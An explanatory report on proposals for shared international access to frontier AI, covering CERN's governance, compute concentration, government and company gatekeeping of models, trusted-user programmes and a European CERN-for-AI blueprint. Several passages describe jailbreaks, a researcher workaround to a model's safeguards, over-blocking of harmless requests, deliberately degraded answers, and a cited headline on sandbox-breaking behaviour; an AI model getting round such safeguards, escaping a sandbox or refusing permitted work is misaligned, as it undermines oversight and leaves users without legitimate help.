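# Proposals for internationally shared access to frontier AI

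## What can be shared, and how CERN shares it

Under proposals for internationally shared access to frontier AI, several states would jointly build, own or use the most capable AI systems, which a few companies in a few countries now hold. The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Under others, a single consortium of states or a joint project of allied governments would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (HLAB), which reported in September 2024, more modestly recommended a network of AI capacity centres and a global fund. The proposals differ in what they would share, from computing time to finished medicines, and their risks differ accordingly.

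### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today. Building such a system takes compute, the processing power needed to train a model and again each time it runs. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model to improve its answers. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run or change the model without the developer's consent. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

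A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A method for predicting how a virus will mutate helps vaccine designers prepare for new strains, but it could also help someone make a strain that escapes the vaccine. General-purpose AI complicates this old problem because the same model may have both the medical skill and the dangerous one, and a developer cannot easily release the first without the second.

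### Four forms of access

The form of access is what a user receives, whether compute, weights, answers to queries, or only finished products. A university laboratory in a country with no AI developer of its own might, for example, want a vaccine against a virus that kills cattle.

Suppose a foreign government gives the laboratory compute, meaning time on several thousand AI chips. The researchers can train a model on their own virus data or run someone else's open-weight model. They choose the problem and keep the results. However, they do not get anyone's frontier model, and the chips will be of little use without engineers and good data. The owner of the chips can meter the hours and cut the connection, but it has to inspect the calculations to learn their purpose. If it ships the chips instead, it also loses the ability to cut off access.

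A copy of a frontier model's weights gives the laboratory much more control. It can run the model on its own or rented machines (weights are useless without compute), train it further on virus sequences, study its inner workings and keep its data private. It can also remove any refusals the developer built in. The owner still has the protection of a licence, and perhaps a claim in court, but it cannot see what the laboratory does, take the file back or use technical means to stop a member of staff from passing it on.

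Most people use AI today by sending queries to a service, which runs the model on the owner's computers and returns answers. The owner keeps the weights, so it can check who the user is, log the questions, refuse some of them and close the account. This arrangement is called structured access. It can allow more than chat, since an owner may let vetted researchers run tests or adjust the model on the owner's own machines. But the laboratory depends on the owner, which can raise the charge, withdraw the model halfway through a project, or infer the laboratory's research plans from its questions.

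When only finished products are shared, the laboratory has no access to the model. The model's owner, or somebody the owner trusts, designs the vaccine and sends doses or a recipe. The recipients cannot use the AI for another purpose, but they also do not learn to design vaccines themselves, and the owner decides which disease to work on next.

Across these forms, the owner mostly gives up control as the recipient gains freedom. Compute doesn't fit this pattern well, because it gives the recipient great freedom but no frontier capability on its own. The forms also differ in whether the owner can reverse them. An owner who starts by answering queries can release the weights later, but going back to answering queries after that would not restore the same control.

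### How unevenly countries hold compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the United States received roughly 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026 and China 10%, leaving 18% for all other countries. Those figures appear in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), a summary of an essay by Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report from Taipei on the same estimates, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026, so the gap has been widening. China has about 18% of the chips by number but a smaller share of computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls.

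The estimate draws mainly on customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, but which can miss smuggled goods. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia, so the 10% figure for China may be somewhat low unless it already accounts for smuggling.

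Other measures give similar results. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15%. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.) Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures electrical capacity instead, and puts AI-oriented data centres at 13.8 gigawatts worldwide in 2024, with 9.2 gigawatts (67%) in the United States. Based on companies' published plans, the total could reach 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 93% of it in ten countries.

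Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave quite different figures, with the United States at 46% of "global computing capacity" and China at 21%, as reported by Li (2026) in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. That phrase may cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips. If it does, Wu's figures do not contradict the others, and the narrower counts are the better guide to frontier AI access.

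Most countries do not appear in these shares. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites University of Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host data centres with the compute for advanced AI development. More than 150 countries have none, and Africa and South America have almost none. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, an account of the same research, reports that 33 countries have AI chips in public cloud data centres and that only 24 of those have infrastructure for training AI.

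The location of AI compute is also a poor guide to who controls it. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A government that wants to share frontier AI would therefore have to buy its own machines, or bargain with or compel the firms that own them, a problem CERN's founders did not face.

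### How CERN works

CERN is an intergovernmental organisation that builds and runs particle accelerators. Twelve European states signed its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect on 29 September 1954. CERN now has 25 Member States, according to its *Our Member States*. The latest, Slovenia, joined in 2025. Another 11 countries, including India, Brazil and Pakistan, are Associate Members.

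Since 2010, CERN membership has been open to states anywhere in the world that meet certain criteria. Under the Convention, the existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one. A new member must also pay a special contribution towards machines the others have already built, and this money reduces what the older members pay.

Every three years the Council, CERN's governing body, sets each member state's share of contributions based on its average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. The Council can adjust the result for special circumstances, such as a low income per head. For 2026, CERN lists Member State contributions totalling 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4% of that, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0%, Italy 9.6% and Estonia 0.17%.

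Each of these states has one vote on the Council. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia for the same vote, and the four largest payers cover 58% of the bill but have only four of the 25 votes. The Council decides ordinary business by simple majority, but CERN's Convention requires two-thirds for the budget, new programmes and the appointment of a Director-General. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, describes only the simple-majority rule. With every state present, the four largest payers cannot pass or block a budget by themselves. A state that falls more than two years behind with its payments loses its vote, unless the Council excuses it.

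CERN has a reputation for choosing experiments on scientific merit. According to CERN's *Experiment Committees*, scientists submit a well-advanced proposal to a scientific committee after an assessment of the cost, machine time, equipment and staff it would need. The committee makes a recommendation, and a Research Board, which also decides the accelerator schedules, makes the final decision. The document does not mention merit as a criterion, but a committee of scientists that already knows the costs would presumably judge proposals mainly on merit. The Convention's articles on membership, voting and contributions give no state a quota of machine time, however much it contributes.

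Physicists also do not have to come from a member state. CERN (2025) counted its users by the location of their home institutes at the end of 2024. Institutes in member states had 7,704 users and institutes elsewhere had 4,702, or 38% of the total. The United States, which has no vote, had 2,101 users, more than any member state; Italy was next with 1,657. Institutes in China had 472. Non-members pay by helping to fund the experiments, because CERN spends much of its budget on the accelerators and covers only part of the experiments' cost. According to CERN, funding agencies from member and non-member states finance, build and operate the experiments on which they collaborate.

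Open rules have not led to equal use of CERN. Institutes in Africa had 123 users in that count, about 1% of the total, and 73 of those were in South Africa. CERN's users come from places that already have physics departments and money for detectors. A rule that granted access to AI on merit would probably have a similar result. Three-quarters of the researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025 had employers in the United States or China, according to Newsroom America's summary of a Carnegie Endowment study.

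A state or institution can lose its standing at CERN for political reasons while its scientists keep some access. Chatham House records that the Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERN lists the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre at Dubna in Russia, as suspended under a resolution of the same month, but the user count for the end of 2024 includes 305 people from the institute.

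Article II of the Convention limits CERN to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN may have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Article III requires members to help with the exchange of people and scientific information, but a less familiar reservation lets a state withhold information if it considers that sharing it would harm its security.

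CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. Hoos and Irgens, two board members of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, count this independence among six reasons for CERN's success, along with its basis in a binding treaty, stable long-term money and the concentration of people in one place. They add that CERN takes only public funding, to protect its decisions from private interests. The Convention does let a Director-General accept gifts and legacies, so far as the Council allows, if they carry no conditions that conflict with CERN's purposes. But it still protects CERN's decisions from private interests by giving companies no seat or vote on the Council.

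### Where the comparison with AI is weak

States pooled their money to build a proton synchrotron that none of them could have afforded alone, and no company was racing to build a better one for profit. A shared AI laboratory would start behind private companies. Chatham House argues that such a body, if it worked on safety, would probably not control the most capable systems itself and would depend on companies for information that they prefer to keep private. It would need structured access to their models and training data. Some tests might even require the ability to copy a model, which could harm the company's business and spread the model before anyone had tested it properly. Researchers who want to work with the best systems might also stay in industry.

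In its May 2025 data, Epoch AI put the hardware for one planned cluster near Atlanta, for OpenAI and Microsoft, at about $13 billion, several times what all 25 member states together pay CERN in a year. World AI compute has also grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a shared centre that bought 1% of the world's AI compute and then stopped buying would hold less than 0.1% two years later. States therefore could not pay for one machine and then use it for decades, as physicists do with an accelerator.

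Data centres are modular, as Chatham House points out, so a new AI institution with money and a supply of chips could grow much faster than a physics laboratory. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine, took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build. An AI institution could also serve users remotely.

The larger difference is the risk of misuse. CERN can publish everything because its results carry little direct risk. Reading a paper on the Higgs boson, the particle whose existence CERN's experiments confirmed, does not give anyone a collider or help them build a weapon. Some of this safety came from the founders' choice of subject. Nuclear physics had obvious military uses in 1953, but the treaty limited CERN to fundamental research on high-energy particles, which was far removed from those uses. An AI laboratory would find it much harder to separate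 safe work from dangerous work, because the skills that make a general-purpose model useful in medicine or programming can often be used to cause harm as well.

Publication also has a different effect in AI, because releasing a model's weights gives away the model itself, while CERN can publish its findings and keep its accelerators. CERN's ban on military work is compatible with its duty to publish. In a frontier AI laboratory the two would conflict, because any army could download and use the published weights even if the laboratory did no military work. A CERN for AI would have to give up some of CERN's openness or accept that risk.

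CERN's way of reviewing its users' work would also be hard to apply to AI. Physics experiments are large, slow and visible, so a committee can study a proposal before anyone builds a detector, and the people CERN invites to work at the laboratory come under the Director-General's authority. A user of an AI service can send hundreds of different requests in a day, and a harmful one may look much like the rest. No committee could read them all in advance, so the checks would have to be partly automatic or apply to the user instead of each request.

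### Four questions for every proposal

Four questions can clarify how a plan for shared AI would work in practice and whom it would let in.

- Form of access: does the user receive compute, weights, answers to queries or only finished products? Much of the owner's later control depends on this choice, and a plan that promises only "access" has not yet made it.
- Country eligibility: which states may take part or benefit, and who decides? The rule may turn on geography, payment, alliance, need or good conduct, and it may separate the states that govern from those that merely use, as CERN does with the United States.
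- Researcher selection: which people or institutions in an eligible country get access, and who picks them? A government that nominates its own researchers will choose differently from an international panel, and either may pass over someone with no established institution behind them.
- Task screening: who checks what the user wants to do with the system, before or during the work, and can they stop it? An eligible country may send a well-qualified researcher who then asks for something dangerous.

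## Who decides access to frontier models now

The company that owns a frontier model decides who may use it, within any limits set by its home government. During 2026 the leading American developers began offering some of their most capable models only to organisations they trusted, and the US government began to limit which organisations those could be. Both the companies and the government changed their rules several times within a few months.

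### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and attackers could have used the same ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners got the model first, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for finding and fixing flaws.

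Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but most organisations had to wait for an invitation. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS staff would contact cloud customers on an allow-list. Other organisations spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was the only non-American government organisation to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

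On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criterion as whether a successful attack on an organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Which countries were eligible therefore depended mostly on whose software the world relied on. A hospital supplier in a country of five million people would struggle to qualify unless it also sold abroad.

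A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Fable 5 would not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on its outputs), and it gave deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. An Anthropic product manager told Axios that the company was being conservative on purpose and that some legitimate security work would suffer.

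### The June directive

Three days after that launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using both versions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June and covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

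Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked his export-control powers as the legal basis for the directive, according to *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026). He acted because researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, reported that they had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any workaround.

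On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. People familiar with the matter put the number at about 100. Fable 5 returned for everyone a few days later. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 was still open only to US-based organisations with federal approval. A power company outside the US that had qualified for Mythos Preview at the start of June could not get Mythos 5 at the end of the month, for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

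Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" on the day Fable 5 launched. By 18 July, Constantin (2026) was arguing in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that power had passed from the companies to the government. Constantin's account is more accurate for the most capable models, although the companies still wrote the safeguards and ran the service.

### OpenAI and Google

On 26 June, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol from the public at the administration's request. Reports differ on how much say the government had in choosing the first users. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, writes that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. The Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* describes vetted partners whose details OpenAI had shared with the authorities, which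 might mean that OpenAI only notified the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have understood the arrangement as government approval: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

OpenAI did not name these customers. It called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release, and worried that such a process would keep advanced tools from developers, security professionals and international partners. The company had already been vetting security researchers and organisations itself for access to models that could speed up their defensive work.

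Both companies were working under an executive order that President Trump had signed in early June. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers offer their most advanced models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, adds that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. Outsiders, including foreign governments waiting for access, therefore cannot check whether a given model is covered.

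OpenAI let Britain's AISI test its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it to the public in September. Google DeepMind had done the same with Gemini 3, according to a British parliamentary question of January 2026 recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had also given the institute early access to their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say. Parliament may therefore not learn which models British officials have examined, even though the government does get early access.

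### The block on Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI has no power to demand access to an American company's model. Since its creation in 2023 it has relied on voluntary agreements, which still gave it access in the summer of 2026. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and could test Mythos 5 even while Washington limited that model to selected American organisations.

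Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK's AISI. It was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also told a House of Commons committee that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

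The explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

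Unlike the June directive, this was an informal request. *ΗΠΑ*, enikos.gr's Greek account of the Politico report, explains that the companies had to choose between withholding their models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers and risking the displeasure of the White House. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) calls it an order, but the other reports describe a request. A company that had lost two products to an export-control letter in June may have seen little difference between the two.

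The stated reason was security. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to a senior US official, the government wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were safe before partners received them. This is partly reasonable, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional holder could leak it. The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is harder to reconcile with Fable 5, whose safeguards the US government and AISI both tested in the weeks before launch. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the government had applied it loosely.

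The block's start date is uncertain. Butcher dates it to September and says it prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which would put the request at the very start of the month. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Both can be true if US reviewers had already finished with Astra.

The administration reversed its decision in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, and Butcher, citing that report, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, the minister for AI. Reuters received no immediate comment from the administration or the two companies, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access resumed, and AISI was one of three outside testers of the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November, according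 to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The restored arrangement is still voluntary, so a future request could interrupt it in the same way.

### Other governments

The European Union waited longer for access. The Financial Times reported in June that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access under the expansion of Project Glasswing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. These reports probably concern different models, since the June programme offered Mythos Preview. Either way, ENISA was a version behind when it began testing because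 it did not have Mythos 5.1.

States without a testing agency or a close alliance with Washington had less bargaining power. When Mythos 5.1 launched, people in the United Arab Emirates could pay for Fable 5.1 like customers elsewhere but could not get Mythos, the stronger version, the technology site tbreak reported. Since October, a government team that tests its own country's systems has been able to apply to Anthropic through the same process as a private firm.

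### How trusted-user programmes work

A trusted-user programme is a form of structured access in which the owner relaxes some of its checks for people whose identity and purpose it has verified.

Anthropic's automatic classifiers sort each request by subject and risk. Fable 5.2's classifiers block high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research tasks. A less capable model answers these requests instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for security and Opus 5 for biology. The laboratory that wants a vaccine against a cattle virus would therefore probably get Opus 5's answers to most of its research requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, so the laboratory could apply there.

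The security programme has the more detailed public rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems to test them; writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
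| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Checks | Photo ID or business registration; account of the work; basic security controls | Also background checks and proof of the team's record | Also proof of authority to test such systems; review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

In April, a Mythos model was available to some 50 organisations. Six months later, the programme let an independent researcher with a passport and a phone camera apply for one. The published criteria contain no nationality test, although Anthropic serves only countries on its own list. But the US government takes part in every review for the top tier, so a foreign electricity operator that wanted this access would have to satisfy both the US government and Anthropic.

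After approving users, Anthropic records their activity by default to look for misuse, and it prohibits some acts, such as extortion or the mass destruction of data, in every tier. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Under one arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and give clients only finished work that the staff have reviewed. One programme can therefore provide different forms of access, with structured access for the firm and finished products for its clients.

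### What the checks can and cannot stop

These measures work best against strangers and repeat offenders. Someone who wants to attack a bank must either get past the classifiers or submit identity documents, and failed attempts are logged. Anthropic requires that customer data for Fable be kept for 30 days so that it can study these attempts and fix the safeguards. It can also close the accounts responsible.

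Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards can fail. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests so that a model gives answers its developer meant to block. Outside testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. It aims to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and to catch the people who use them.

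Dual use is a more basic problem because a dangerous request can look routine. The Amazon researchers' method worked because a list of repairs to a program is also a list of its weak points. A classifier that blocked every request for repairs would stop ordinary programmers from using the model to fix their own code. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, around half of the earlier blocks probably stopped harmless work.

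Identity checks have different limits. Applicants attest to many of their own security controls, and an honest organisation may employ a dishonest person or lose a password. The caps of 75 and 25 users reduce but do not eliminate that danger. Verification also does little to establish what a user intends, since a skilled tester with real certificates could still attack a target without authorisation.

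Checking who uses a model does not protect it from theft. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent a hostile state from stealing their models. A company also cannot control what its rivals release. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

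### Should companies have this discretion?

Speed is a good argument for letting developers decide who gets access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners without waiting for a law or a treaty, and by early June those partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. An international committee would probably have needed that long just to agree on its rules of procedure. Defenders' advantage over attackers may last less than a year, so taking a few extra months to choose which defenders get access would waste much of it.

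The owner is also well placed to judge misuse, because it sees the logs and knows how its safeguards fail. Sharing those logs with a board of many governments would expose its customers' unfixed flaws to every state on the board. A company that might be sued when its model helps an attacker also has good reason to choose its users carefully, and it would be unfair to blame it for customers somebody else picked. But fear of liability can make a company too cautious. A small laboratory abroad brings in little revenue but can cost the company as much as a large customer if something goes wrong, so the easiest decision is to turn it away.

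A rejected applicant to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program may reapply after seven days, but the new application also goes to Anthropic. The company may also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This gives it serious power over a firm that has built its security work around Mythos. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who created AISI, objected more broadly that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and said that task belongs to democratic institutions.

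Commercial motives are hard to rule out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first to receive Mythos Preview, and all three sell Claude through their clouds. They also run software that much of the world depends on, so a neutral panel might well have chosen them too. The conflict of interest is clearer in Fable 5's poor answers about building advanced AI. Anthropic can defend these as a safety measure, but they also hinder anyone who wants to compete with it, including a publicly funded laboratory.

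Washington is more open to the charge of national favouritism than the companies are, though the result for users abroad was the same. Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to more than 15 countries in June and said it wanted to go much further, but the US government then shut foreigners out of the next model. British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology firms when AISI missed out on Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. RUSI objects that decisions about access have quietly moved out of open politics as governments come to treat frontier AI as a matter of national security.

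Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools, but in June only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. A company can choose 200 partners individually, but to choose many more it needs rules, and other people can then reasonably ask to help write them. Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. In April it suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing, though it did not say which countries would belong to the body. After the June directive, it said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

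## A European CERN for AI

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, called in 2017 for an international AI laboratory modeled on CERN. European researchers soon took up the idea, mainly through the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe (CLAIRE, now called Cairne). CLAIRE wanted a large central facility with supercomputers used only for AI. According to Science|Business, a news service on research policy, CLAIRE and the robotics association euRobotics asked for €100 billion over six years. That would average about €17 billion a year, more than ten times what CERN's members pay annually.

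In April 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a much narrower version, a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which would give academic researchers computing power, cloud services, good data and training. They did not estimate its cost. Holger Hoos, a founder of CLAIRE, was pleased that the idea was gaining support but objected that the advisers had left out engineering, manufacturing and public administration. He also feared that the Commission could set up a "distributed" institute cheaply by renaming existing programmes that did not work well.

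Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while seeking a second term as Commission President. By then the phrase could mean either a service for scientists who want to use AI in their own fields or a laboratory that builds frontier AI. The two need different staff and very different budgets. The Commission has mostly pursued the service, while the most detailed published design is for a laboratory.

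### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution that would pioneer "the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. Under the proposal, it would not have to match the American companies at the start, but should eventually be able to advance the most powerful systems in the world.

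The institution would run four kinds of research programme. Foundational programmes would study why models behave as they do and how to make them reliable. Scaling programmes would train large models using the best of those methods, and applied programmes would turn the models into tools for jobs such as running a power grid. Hardware programmes would design more efficient chips. The proposal would reserve at least a quarter of all spending on compute and staff for foundational work, on the expectation that money would otherwise drift towards quick results.

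The Centre estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Most of the money would have to come upfront from the EU, member governments and companies, with some later income from licensing models and renting out spare compute. Spending would continue after the first three years because AI chips last about four years on average and would need replacing. The Centre first published the estimate in 2024, and world AI compute has since grown so quickly that the same sum would now buy a much smaller share of it.

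The research programmes would follow the example of ARPA (now DARPA), the US defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. ARPA gives talented programme directors a fixed term, a hard problem and wide freedom over spending, and it accepts that many programmes will fail. Petropoulos and colleagues would consider the whole project a success if only a tenth of its programmes met their goals.

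A prospective director would answer an open call or apply to work on a subject the institution had already chosen. The director would then spend three months refining the plan with a panel of independent experts, who would advise the leadership on whether to approve it. Approved programmes would go into a lower or an upper security tier. Those in the lower tier would mostly run through a network of universities and firms across Europe. Programmes with sensitive results, such as cybersecurity methods that an attacker could also use, would almost always stay with in-house teams in a secure central building. Each programme would last five to seven years, so most would need new chips before they finished.

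### Who would control it

Member countries would control the institution through a Member Representative Board. Each government would nominate one political representative, whom the board would have to approve by a supermajority, and the European Commission might hold an extra seat to break ties. The board would appoint the Executive Director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions on training and releasing models, but it would not handle daily management.

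Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists for the board because they think AI is already political, and that a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence. They would partly weight votes by how much each country invests, whereas CERN gives every member one vote. This is probably realistic, since a government that pays several billion euros will want more than one vote among some thirty. But they warn that countries with too much influence over programme funding would favour their own industries. Keeping the board out of daily decisions reduces that risk, but the largest contributors would still have the most say over who runs the institution.

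Two boards of outside experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the institution was keeping to its purpose, publish some of its findings and advise the Director of Research on the first programmes. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the politicians' approval. The Scaling and Deployment Board would recommend which projects to enlarge and how widely to release the resulting models. It would also help write the institution's safety and security rules, share responsibility for enforcing them and audit how well they worked, so it would partly be auditing its own work.

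Neither expert board could release a model or block its release. If enough governments wanted a model's weights published, they would be published even if the experts advised against it.

### Which countries could join

The founding members would be the EU states, the other countries of the European Economic Area (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and three trusted partners from outside (the UK, Switzerland and Canada). According to the Centre for Future Generations, these three have strong AI research and can afford substantial contributions. Including them from the start would also show that the admission rules work for countries outside the EU, which would make later expansion easier.

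Later applicants could become full or partial members. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less but would be limited to less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both would have to meet criteria set in advance, which might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and the standards would be stricter for full members.

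An applicant would negotiate through a "champion", an existing member that acts as its main contact, and the members would then vote. Singapore's Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact, already uses this method. Changes to the expansion policy could require a supermajority both of all full members and of the founders, so the founders could block a change even after newcomers outnumbered them. The members could suspend or expel a country that shared technology without permission or deliberately obstructed the institution's work.

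These rules would suit a rich democracy that already has allies in the EU. A country's need for AI would not count towards its admission. If the government of the laboratory that wants a cattle vaccine could not pay or find a champion, the laboratory would have to rely on a smaller provision that lets universities and firms from non-member countries join particular programmes under strict security rules. Even a company in a full member state could lose access if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government.

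### Who could use the models

Under the blueprint's plan, the form of access depends on how dangerous a model is. The institution would begin by releasing its models openly, so that small firms and start-ups could build on them without training their own. Anyone could download these models, including people in countries that had paid nothing.

If a model was too risky to publish, for example because it was skilled at cyberattacks or synthetic biology, the institution would license the weights to "qualified firms" that helped fund its programmes. Those firms would build products on the model or offer it to customers through their own services. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the institution would keep the weights and answer users' queries itself, through a new product team. The proposal favours licensing over running a service so that the institution can concentrate on research.

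The open stage is now less important than it looked in early 2025. The blueprint's test would require a European laboratory whose model matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public, to start with licences or queries. The laboratory might never publish a model while it was still at the frontier.

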